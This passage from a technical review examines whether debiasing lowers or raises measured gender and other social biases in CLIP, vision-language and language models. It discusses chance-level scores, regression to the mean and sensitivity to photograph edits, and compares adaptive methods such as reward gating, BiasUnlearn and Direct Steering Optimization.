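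| Change in the wrong direction | 14 WarBias adapters | already below 50, some only slightly |
| | all three models, female-stereotyped jobs | 21 to 28 points from balance |
| | Qwen3-4B, Chinese personas | high |
| Spillover | Bielik-11B, Chinese personas | low |
| | untargeted biases in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* | not compared |

Harmful overshoot mostly affected models that began near balance, as expected from the arithmetic. But changes in the wrong direction happened in models with both low and high baseline bias, often because the training was designed for a bias that the model didn't have.

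## Whether a small rise is real or an error of measurement

Many of the rises in measured bias described so far are small, and few of the studies repeated their training or tested a model on a second set of images. Some of these models may not have become more biased. Low scores are more likely than high ones to rise by chance, so this possibility matters most for weakly biased models.

### The score that chance alone produces

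MaxSkew for two groups can't fall below zero. An excess of either men or women raises it, so even a search that picked people at random would get a positive score.

Suppose a program draws 100 images at random from a large pool that is half images of men and half images of women. The share of men in the draw varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√100, or 0.05. Its average distance from 0.5 is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.04. A typical draw is therefore split 54 to 46, and its MaxSkew is ln(0.54/0.50), about 0.08. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.016, the average distance is 0.013 and the typical MaxSkew is about 0.025.

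Averaging over many queries doesn't bring a perfectly fair model's score down to zero, because no query can have a negative score to cancel a positive one. In the top 1,000, the model's average would settle at about 0.025 however many queries the researchers used, while a signed score would average out to zero.

These figures are only a rough guide because a real search isn't a random draw. CLIP returns the same results every time for the same query and images, so chance enters only through the researchers' choice of queries and images. Similar pictures also tend to rank together. If the top 1,000 consisted of 250 clusters of four similar pictures, and each cluster showed only one gender, the chance score would double to about 0.05. If the top 1,000 came from a pool of only 2,000 pictures, the chance score would fall to about 0.018.

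Other measures of bias also tend to be above zero when there is no bias. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined scores that summarise how much a model's accuracy differs between groups, and found that sampling noise inflated all of them. For the variance between groups, the expected score is the true variance plus the average sampling variance. In one simulation, the model was equally accurate (80%) for 100 groups of 50 people. The sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032, so the groups' measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points.

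Error bars may not reveal the problem. Researchers often calculate them with the bootstrap, which resamples the test data many times and recalculates the score each time. In this simulation, none of the 95% intervals from 1,000 repetitions contained the true value of zero, because resampling adds new noise to the noise already in the data. After Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero. They didn't test MaxSkew, but a bootstrap interval around a low MaxSkew could fail in the same way.

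### Low scores that rise without any training

Unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by ones closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is large and when researchers follow up only cases selected by baseline value. Picking out the least biased model in a study is selection by baseline value.

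Suppose the true biases of a group of models average 6 points with a standard deviation of 2, and the test adds random error that also has a standard deviation of 2. Half of the variance in the scores is then error, so a model's second score will on average be halfway between its first score and 6. Suppose also that debiasing lowers every model's true bias by exactly 1 point.

| Score before | Expected score on a second test, no training | Expected score after debiasing |
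|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 |

A comparison of the first and last columns suggests that debiasing harmed the weakly biased model and helped the strongly biased one most.

Measurement error has a smaller effect on the comparison when researchers use the same images before and after training, because much of the error is then the same both times. But a model may have a low bias score because its errors about men and women happen to cancel out, and almost any training could upset that balance.

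A small rise in bias after debiasing should be compared with the change in score when the model is not debiased. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people can easily mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a programme, and recommends using a control group or observations from periods without any intervention. For a vision-language model, one option is to retest the original model with new images and questions. Another is a sham fine-tune, which uses the same learning rate and number of steps as the debiasing but neutral data, such as captioned pictures of furniture. The retest measures the error in the score, while the sham fine-tune also shows how much fine-tuning itself changes the score.

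*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* came close to this by also fine-tuning its three language models on the original text, which changed the female share of completions by 1 to 11 points. But the original text wasn't neutral, since most of its gendered words were male.

A sham fine-tune also needs several runs. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews earlier research in which changing only the random seed greatly changed measured fairness. One re-examination of debiasing methods for clinical text found no significant improvement after allowing for this variation. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, comparing five debiasing runs with five sham runs could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 points or more.

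### How the photographs affect the score

Real photographs of men and women also differ in their objects, colours and backgrounds, so a gender gap in a model's answers may partly reflect those differences. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four collections of photographs with gender labels: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. A classifier that saw only a list of the objects in each picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. (The list could include items such as a skirt.)

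They then shifted the colours, changed the brightness, masked 10% to 30% of the objects or blurred the background, and measured bias again. In a check on 200 pictures, people still identified the labelled gender at least 99.5% of the time. Without retraining, even the mildest changes shifted bias scores by up to 175% in generative models and 43% in CLIP and similar models.

The 175% increase is small in percentage points. When the researchers slightly blurred the backgrounds in COCO-gender, the gap between mPLUG-Owl3-7B's rates of "yes" answers for men and women grew from 0.92 to 2.53 points. No change to the photographs moved any model's gap by more than about 2.1 points. Hirota and colleagues did not calculate percentage changes for gaps below 0.5 points, because dividing by such small numbers gives unstable results.

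The measured bias of some nearly neutral models changed sign. InternVL-2.5-8B went from −0.09 to +0.23 points on COCO-gender with a blurrier background, and mPLUG-Owl3-7B went from +0.21 to −0.12 on PHASE with 30% of the objects masked. A small shift that changes the sign after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show overshoot.

Which model counts as weakly biased can also depend on the photographs. Of the five models ranked, Qwen2-VL-7B had the smallest gap on FACET, at 0.65 points, but two others had gaps of 0.68 and 0.72. With 20% of the objects masked, Qwen2-VL-7B's gap was 1.20, the second largest.

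Using the same photographs before and after fine-tuning avoids part of this problem. But fine-tuning may change how much a model relies on backgrounds or objects, which would alter its score even if its response to gender stayed the same.

Contrastive models were also sensitive to edits to the photographs. Masking objects lowered MaxSkew in almost every test, while blurring backgrounds usually raised it. But chance is unlikely to explain the bias itself. According to the appendix of *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, MaxSkew in the top 1,000 was between 0.126 and 0.245 for the unaltered photographs, about five to ten times the chance level of 0.025.

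Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how sensitive each bias score is to such changes. They suggest a combined score, bias × (1 + αΔ), where Δ is the relative shift and α sets its weight. Since Δ is the shift divided by the bias, the combined score equals the bias plus α times the shift in points. In their example, a model with a gap of 5 points and a shift of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 3 points and a shift of 50%. The combined score is lower for the first model only if α is greater than 2.

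### Low scores that hide a bias

A model can also have a strong bias and still score low. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, gave four generative models over 800 pictures, covering 15 occupations, of people whose gender wasn't visible, such as workers in full protective gear. When asked what the person was doing, two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost always avoided gendered words. LLaVA sometimes used them, usually male ones.

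When the researchers asked the models to guess "male" or "female", all four mostly answered "male". They gave that answer for 72% to 97% of the babysitters and 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women. Makeup artists were the only group that all four consistently labeled female.

These percentages show which way a model leans but not how strongly. If a model always gives its more probable answer, a probability of 0.51 for "male" is enough to produce "male" every time. A stereotype score could fail to show this default, because a model that called everyone male would score a balanced 50 on a test with equal numbers of male- and female-stereotyped jobs.

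Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for parts of each picture with those for gendered words. For some jobs, including babysitting, the picture vectors were often closer to the female words even though the answer was "male". Female associations peaked in the middle layers and weakened before the output, while male associations grew stronger throughout.

They warn that biases suppressed by earlier training may resurface after fine-tuning. A model could then give more biased answers even if the debiasing didn't overshoot, because the bias was there all along and the initial test would have missed it.

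Refusals can also hide bias. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried 300 prompts from each of four bias tests on five models, which refused or gave otherwise unusable answers 35% to 100% of the time. They then attached a photograph of the supposed user and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. No model refused, and all 20 models tested this way wrote different kinds of characters for men and women, such as more mechanics for men and more nurses for women.

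Chance may explain some of the study's other results. In one task, a language model judged which explanation of a term was more technical, the one written for a man or the one written for a woman. If each term had 100 comparisons, a fair model would score at least about 4 by chance on the study's scale of 0 to 100, and 15 of the 20 models scored below 4 for gender. The gender scores for stories were much higher, at 14 to 48, though chance contributes to those too.

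### Debiasing compared with well-tuned ordinary training

Poor training settings could also make debiasing look harmful. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared 13 debiasing methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, tunes the settings for each method and dataset and averages five runs. Many of the methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training, and the choice of optimiser, learning rate and initial weights clearly affected fairness. This is a reason to be cautious about the LLaVA-1.5-13B result, because Girrbach and colleagues used one learning rate for all five of their models.

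NH-Fair's training experiments use image classifiers, and 11 of the 13 methods train a new classifier instead of correcting an already trained one. The experiments can still show whether debiasing goes wrong more often when ordinary training leaves little bias. The table gives the accuracy gap between two groups in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Images | Gap with ordinary training | Methods with a larger gap |
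|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 0.87 ± 0.51 | 10 of 12 |
| UTKFace | 2.26 ± 0.65 | 9 of 13 |
| Waterbirds | 2.87 ± 0.85 | 6 of 13 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 2.92 ± 1.14 | 4 of 13 |
| HAM10000 | 4.11 ± 2.08 | 7 of 13 |
| FACET | 4.31 ± 1.13 | 8 of 13 |
| CelebA | 6.76 ± 0.34 | 10 of 13 |

(The groups in Waterbirds are backgrounds behind birds, and the two medical collections, Fitzpatrick17k and HAM10000, use a different measure of accuracy.)

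Gaps larger than the baseline were common where the baseline was lowest, but also where it was highest. On FairFace, ordinary training had a gap of 0.87 points, and some methods had more than twice that. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had a gap of 1.93 ± 0.28, about four standard errors above ordinary training. But the baseline may be close to what sampling noise alone would produce. If the test set has about 10,000 photographs, even a perfectly fair classifier with the same accuracy would have an average gap of about 0.75 points, which would leave the methods almost no room to improve.

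Tan and colleagues also tested CLIP without further training its encoders. On FairFace, where CLIP's gap was only 0.34, FairerCLIP raised it to 0.86 and another method, SFID, raised it to 2.40 ± 0.54. On CelebA, where the gap was 15.97, FairerCLIP lowered it to 15.56 and SFID to 13.69. Either harm from debiasing weakly biased models or regression to the mean could produce this pattern. A fair model with CLIP's accuracy would have an average gap of about 0.8 on FairFace, so a score of 0.34 would be lucky even for a fair model. Regression to the mean therefore explains the rise to 0.86 more easily than the rise to 2.40.

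CLIP's standard deviation on FairFace was 0.00, probably only because every run used the same model and photographs. On UTKFace it was 0.60. The model was again the same, so the variation probably came from changes in the test photographs.

### Results that chance doesn't easily explain

The WarBias results for language models don't fit the pattern of regression to the mean, which should raise low scores and lower high ones. Even among scores that started below 50, training lowered most. Among models that started above 50, scores fell by about the same amount on average whether the baseline was lower or higher, whereas regression would have made the higher scores fall more.

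Qwen3-0.6B's overshoot on male-stereotyped jobs is also hard to attribute to chance. Training on the simple gender swaps raised its female share by 49 points, while training on the original text lowered it by 7. Variation between random seeds would have to be very large to explain the difference.

The evidence from vision-language models is weaker. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored as more biased after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but both results use the same baseline score, so both would look like increases if that score was low by chance. Full fine-tuning left the model more biased than LoRA did. A low baseline can't explain that difference, but variation between training runs could. The small rises in CLIP's search scores after embedding edits would be more convincing if they appeared again with new photographs.

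The increase in bias in Idefics3-8B is more likely to be real, because it was far larger than the variation between draws, but it came from examples in the prompt rather than fine-tuning. No one appears to have tested a weakly biased vision-language model with repeated debiasing runs and a sham fine-tune for comparison.

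## Methods that fit the correction to the bias found

Instead of applying a fixed correction, a developer can measure the bias and use the measurement to set the correction. Five recent designs do this, but only some weaken the correction as the bias approaches zero. The others keep it strong and reverse it once the bias changes direction, which works only if the measurement is accurate.

### Reward gating for CLIP

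Han and colleagues adapt CLIP separately for each search query and restore its original weights before the next one. They use a gate to limit debiasing to queries that seem to need it. The gate takes the image that best matches the query and compares that match score with the image's average score for prompts such as "a photo of a male person". If the query's score is less than 0.02 higher, the model is debiased. A picture of a fire engine should match "fire engine" far better than any prompt about people, so that query should not trigger debiasing.

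The gate therefore detects whether a query is about people, not whether its results are biased. It opened for 99.9% of queries on UTKFace and 99.8% on FACET, but only 0.1% on ImageNet. A query about people would still open the gate if its results were already balanced, so any protection against added bias has to come from the reward.

When the gate opens, the method estimates each group's share, p, of the 1,024 best-matching images. If an image clearly belongs to one group, its reward falls by λ(p − 1/C), where p is that group's share, C is the number of groups and λ is a fixed weight. This part of the reward shrinks to zero as the imbalance does. With two groups and 70% men, a picture of a man loses 0.2λ and a picture of a woman gains 0.2λ. At 55% men the amount is 0.05λ, at 50% it is zero, and below 50% pictures of men gain instead.

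The actual changes to the model may not shrink as smoothly. The optimiser is a version of Adam, which can take nearly full-sized steps even when the gradient is small, although the method takes only ten steps per query. The method also estimates the shares from each group's average vector, so an error in those averages would change the point at which it stops correcting.

Gender MaxSkew fell in all 12 comparisons with the original CLIP, from a range of 0.066–0.485 to 0.030–0.137. But when ViT-B/32 searched UTKFace with group averages from the same collection, NDKL, which covers the whole ranking, rose for gender (0.032 to 0.038), age (0.253 to 0.283) and race (0.213 to 0.281), even though MaxSkew fell for all three. This may be because the reward treats the 1,024 images as a single set, so one group can still cluster near the top.

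The gate mainly protects accuracy. In a test that appears to concern age bias in ViT-B/16, debiasing every query gave almost the same MaxSkew as using the gate (0.149 against 0.151) but cut ImageNet accuracy from 70.4% to 54.0%. With no balancing reward, MaxSkew was 0.604, compared with 0.421 for the original CLIP, so if the gate wrongly stays shut, the remaining adaptation can increase bias.

The method slows each query from about 4.5 milliseconds with the original CLIP to 111 with the gate shut and 467 with it open. The threshold of 0.02 also doesn't suit every model. With BLIP, it opened the gate for only 86% of UTKFace queries and for 8% of ImageNet queries, so a developer would have to reset the threshold.

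### Counter-stereotype debiasing

Plain fine-tuning on balanced pictures treats every picture alike, but Cheng and colleagues also developed a version that gives more weight to pictures of groups the model under-represents. It assigns each picture the skew of the person's gender, race or age, whichever is largest in absolute value for that concept. If the skew is positive, the method keeps the picture with probability 1/(1 + skew). If the skew is negative, it keeps the picture and adds copies of similar ones, with more copies the further the skew is below zero. It also multiplies each picture's loss by e^(−skew).

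The next table shows how strongly these rules weight a picture on average.

| Skew | Average copies | Loss weight | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| +0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| −0.5 | 1.33 | 1.65 | 2.20 |

At a skew of 0.5 in each direction, under-represented pictures count more than five times as much as over-represented ones, but at 0.05 they count only about 1.2 times as much. The extra correction fades as intended, but at zero skew training continues as plain fine-tuning on balanced pictures, which can itself change the bias. Because each picture's weight depends on its most skewed attribute, a model with little gender bias may still get a strong correction for age or race.

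The method resamples the pictures once before each pass through the data. If a model becomes balanced halfway through a pass, the sampling will keep pushing it in the same direction until the next pass.

The weighted version did better than both the original model and plain fine-tuning in all 24 combinations of model, test and score. On the new pictures, it cut LLaVA-7B's MaxSkew@C from 1.48 to 0.56, compared with 0.81 for plain fine-tuning. This means the model's most over-represented groups went from more than four times their fair share to about 1.8 times. No general benchmark score fell by more than about half a point.

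Each training run took about 18 GPU-hours. Preparing the data may be a larger burden, since the method requires pictures labeled for gender, race, age and the concept shown, and a skew measurement for each combination of group and concept.

### BiasUnlearn

Liu and colleagues designed BiasUnlearn for text-only language models. Its loss has three parts:

loss = 0.4 × forgetting + 0.4 × retention + 0.2 × drift

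The forgetting part lowers the probability of stereotypes, the retention part raises the probability of anti-stereotypes, and the drift part keeps predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's. The first two don't fade when stereotypes and anti-stereotypes are equally probable, because the effect of the forgetting part depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, and the effect of the retention part depends on how improbable the anti-stereotypes still are.

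Several safeguards are meant to keep the model from overcorrecting. A few anti-stereotypes in the forget set push the model slightly the other way. The method also checks the stereotype score on a development set, a small collection kept apart from the training and test data. If the score for one type of bias drops below 50, the method swaps that type's forget and retain sets, which reverses the push. Training ends when every type is within 2 points of 50.

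| Model | Stereotype score before | After | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 62.7 | 50.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT2-large | 64.3 | 50.6 | −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2 | 49.9 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.7 | 51.7 | −0.4 |

The correction grew with the baseline, from 11.9 points in GPT2-medium to 16.0 in Llama-3-8B, so the controls seem to have worked here. But in a separate test on GPT2-large, the score after 1,000 steps was 44.7 without the anti-stereotypes in the forget set and 43.1 without the drift penalty. The paper doesn't mention turning off the swaps for this test, so swapping alone may not be enough to keep a model's score at 50.

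Makovska and colleagues later trained adapters with BiasUnlearn, and many overshot, possibly because the checks are noisy. The original development set has only 50 items for each type of bias, so each item is worth 2 points and a perfectly balanced model's score has a standard error of about 7. If the items are independent, such a model would score within 2 points of 50 on a single type in about a third of checks, and on all four types at once in about 1%. A model with a true score of 60 would pass on a single type about one time in eight. The method may therefore stop too early, continue too long or swap the sets when it shouldn't.

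The checks may also use a different score from the final test. The WarBias score, for example, is much lower than a score based on total probability. A developer who ran the checks with total probability would keep training long after the WarBias score had crossed 50. Liu and colleagues used different checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) for their StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs results, so evidently no single stopping point suited both tests.

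A swap can also come too late to undo the added bias. BiasUnlearn lowers the learning rate steadily during training, so if the rate falls to zero by the end, training after a swap four-fifths of the way through starts at only a fifth of the initial rate. If a developer trains for a fixed number of steps without the checks, no swap happens and training continues in the same direction.

BiasUnlearn needs only a few hundred training steps, which the researchers ran on four A100 GPUs. It also needs matched stereotypes and anti-stereotypes, and a development set large enough to show reliably whether the model scores above or below 50.

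### Direct Steering Optimization

*DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps a model's original weights and learns small changes to its internal activations. A setting called λ controls the strength of the changes and can be adjusted after training. The researchers showed vision-language models a man and a woman with the same occupation and asked, for example, "Who is the doctor?" A fair model should choose the man and the woman equally often.

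Direct Steering Optimization (DSO) uses reinforcement learning. For each occupation, it checks whether the model gives the stereotyped answer or the opposite one more often. The more common answer gets a reward of −1 and the other gets +1. If p is the probability of the stereotyped answer, the average push on that answer's log-odds is p(1 − p) times the difference between its reward and the other answer's.

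| p | Reward for stereotyped answer | Reward for opposite answer | Expected reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 | −0.42 |
| 0.5 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | +1 | −1 | −0.4 | +0.42 |

The push changes direction at balance (0.5) and is strongest near that point. At exactly 0.5 it still points away from the stereotype, because the method breaks ties by treating the stereotyped answer as the more common one. Near balance, we expect the model to move back and forth in small steps rather than overshoot far.

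That depends on identifying the more common answer correctly, which is harder when bias is weak. If the method used five answers per occupation, it would misidentify the more common one 16% of the time at p = 0.7 and 41% at p = 0.55. The researchers trained on only 600 examples, so they may have had few for each occupation.

Their main score, per-occupation bias, is the absolute difference between the rates of stereotyped and opposite answers, averaged across occupations. The table gives this score at full strength, along with accuracy when the two people have different jobs and only one answer is right.

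| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7% | 15.9% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8% | 8.7% | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9% | 10.7% | 92.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5% | 15.0% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 30.2% | 23.4% | 94.8% | 88.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's bias score may have fallen as low as the test allows. If the test had about 80 comparisons for each occupation, a perfectly fair model would score about 9% by chance. Most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy loss was avoidable, since setting λ to 0.2 gave a bias of 15.4% and an accuracy of 95.7%.

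The supplement to *DSO* compares its method with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations. The researchers asked Gemma-3-12B whom to hire and also measured its signed gap, the average difference between stereotyped and opposite answers with the sign kept.

| Method | Per-occupation bias | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | +0.8 |
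| CAA | 65.4% | −13.2 |
| DSO, full strength | 19.8% | +13.5 |

Gemma-3-12B had almost no bias on the signed average but was strongly biased within occupations. The fixed correction pushed the average well past zero and nearly doubled the bias within occupations. DSO, which corrects each occupation in its own direction, roughly halved that bias.

But DSO also moved the signed average away from zero. Suppose half of the occupations leaned towards stereotyped answers by 37.5 points and the other half leaned the opposite way by 35.9. If training reduced these leanings to 33.3 and 6.3, it would produce the scores in the table. Neither group of occupations would be more biased than before, but their biases would no longer cancel out. A developer who looked only at the signed average would wrongly conclude that DSO had increased bias.

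### Shrinking the correction when the estimate is noisy

The designs so far treat the measured bias as if it were the true bias. In *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use a statistical rule that allows for measurement error. They studied models that predict how much a treatment, such as a promotional offer, affects each person. These predictions can be too high or too low on average for a particular group. Subtracting the full estimated error can make the predictions worse for small or noisy groups, so they subtract only a fraction of it.

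Let b be the true bias and B the measured bias, which is correct on average but has a standard error of σ. If the correction subtracts γB, the remaining bias has an average of (1 − γ)b and a variance of γ²σ². Its expected squared size is therefore

(1 − γ)²b² + γ²σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives −2(1 − γ)b² + 2γσ² = 0, so the best fraction is

γ = b²/(b² + σ²)

The table applies this rule with a standard error of 4 points. The last three columns show the typical remaining bias (the square root of its expected square).

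| True bias | Best fraction | No correction | Full correction | Best fraction applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.90 | 12 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 4 | 1.0 |

Full correction does harm on average whenever the true bias is smaller than the standard error of its measurement. This is a separate reason for weakly biased models to get worse, and it applies even if the correction removes exactly the measured bias.

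In practice the true bias is unknown. Because noise adds σ² to the average value of B², a simple estimate of b² is B² − σ², or zero if that is negative. Suppose a developer measures a bias of 5 points with a standard error of 4. The estimate of b² is 25 − 16 = 9, so the fraction to subtract is 9/25, or 0.36. The developer would subtract 1.8 points instead of 5. If the measured bias is no larger than its standard error, this version of the rule makes no correction.

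Idefics3-8B's measured baseline bias of −1.45 points comes from a single mistake and has a standard error of about 1.44, so the rule would remove only about 1% of it.

The rule takes little computation, but it requires a reliable standard error, which Persson and colleagues suggest estimating with the bootstrap. Applying the rule to fine-tuning is harder, because a developer can't directly subtract 1.8 points from a model. The developer could scale down a LoRA update or lower λ in DSO, but the effect isn't proportional to the setting. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a λ of 0.2 gave about 60% of the full-strength reduction. The developer would have to measure the bias at several strengths and choose the one that brings it closest to the target.

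### Results at the lowest baselines

None of these studies chose models for their low bias. For each of the four debiasing methods, the closest evidence comes from the test with the lowest baseline bias.

| Method | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gating | CLIP ViT-B/32, gender on UTKFace (MaxSkew) | 0.066 | 0.050 or 0.054 |
| Counter-stereotype debiasing | LLaVA-13B, SocialCounterfactuals (MaxSkew@C) | 0.380 | 0.372 |
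| BiasUnlearn | Mistral-7B-Instruct, religion (stereotype score) | 53.8 | 48.5 |
| DSO | Llama-3.2-11B, hiring on GenderBias-VL (per-occupation bias) | 14.8% | 12.4% |

(Reward gating has two results because the researchers took the group averages from two collections.)

None of the four backfired, but the improvements are small. For reward gating, the fall to 0.054 amounts to about six pictures in the top 1,000. Han and colleagues also report that MaxSkew for ViT-L/14 fell from 0.185 to 0.055 on UTKFace. But Zhang and colleagues reported baselines for that model of 0.185 on FairFace and 0.066 on UTKFace. If the baselines were mixed up, this is a second weakly biased case with a slight improvement.

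LLaVA-13B's result is useful because plain fine-tuning had raised the same score to 0.405. Resampling alone gave 0.384 and loss weighting alone gave 0.391, both slightly worse than the original model. The score fell below the original model's only when Cheng and colleagues combined the two methods, and they report no repeated runs.

Mistral-7B-Instruct overshot but ended 1.5 points from balance instead of 3.8. The religion test has only 159 items, so a difference this small could easily be chance. For Llama-3.2-11B, the 2.4-point fall is about twice its standard error if the two measurements are independent. An instruction not to discriminate lowered the bias further, to 8.4%, but also cut accuracy from 93.7% to 87.2%.
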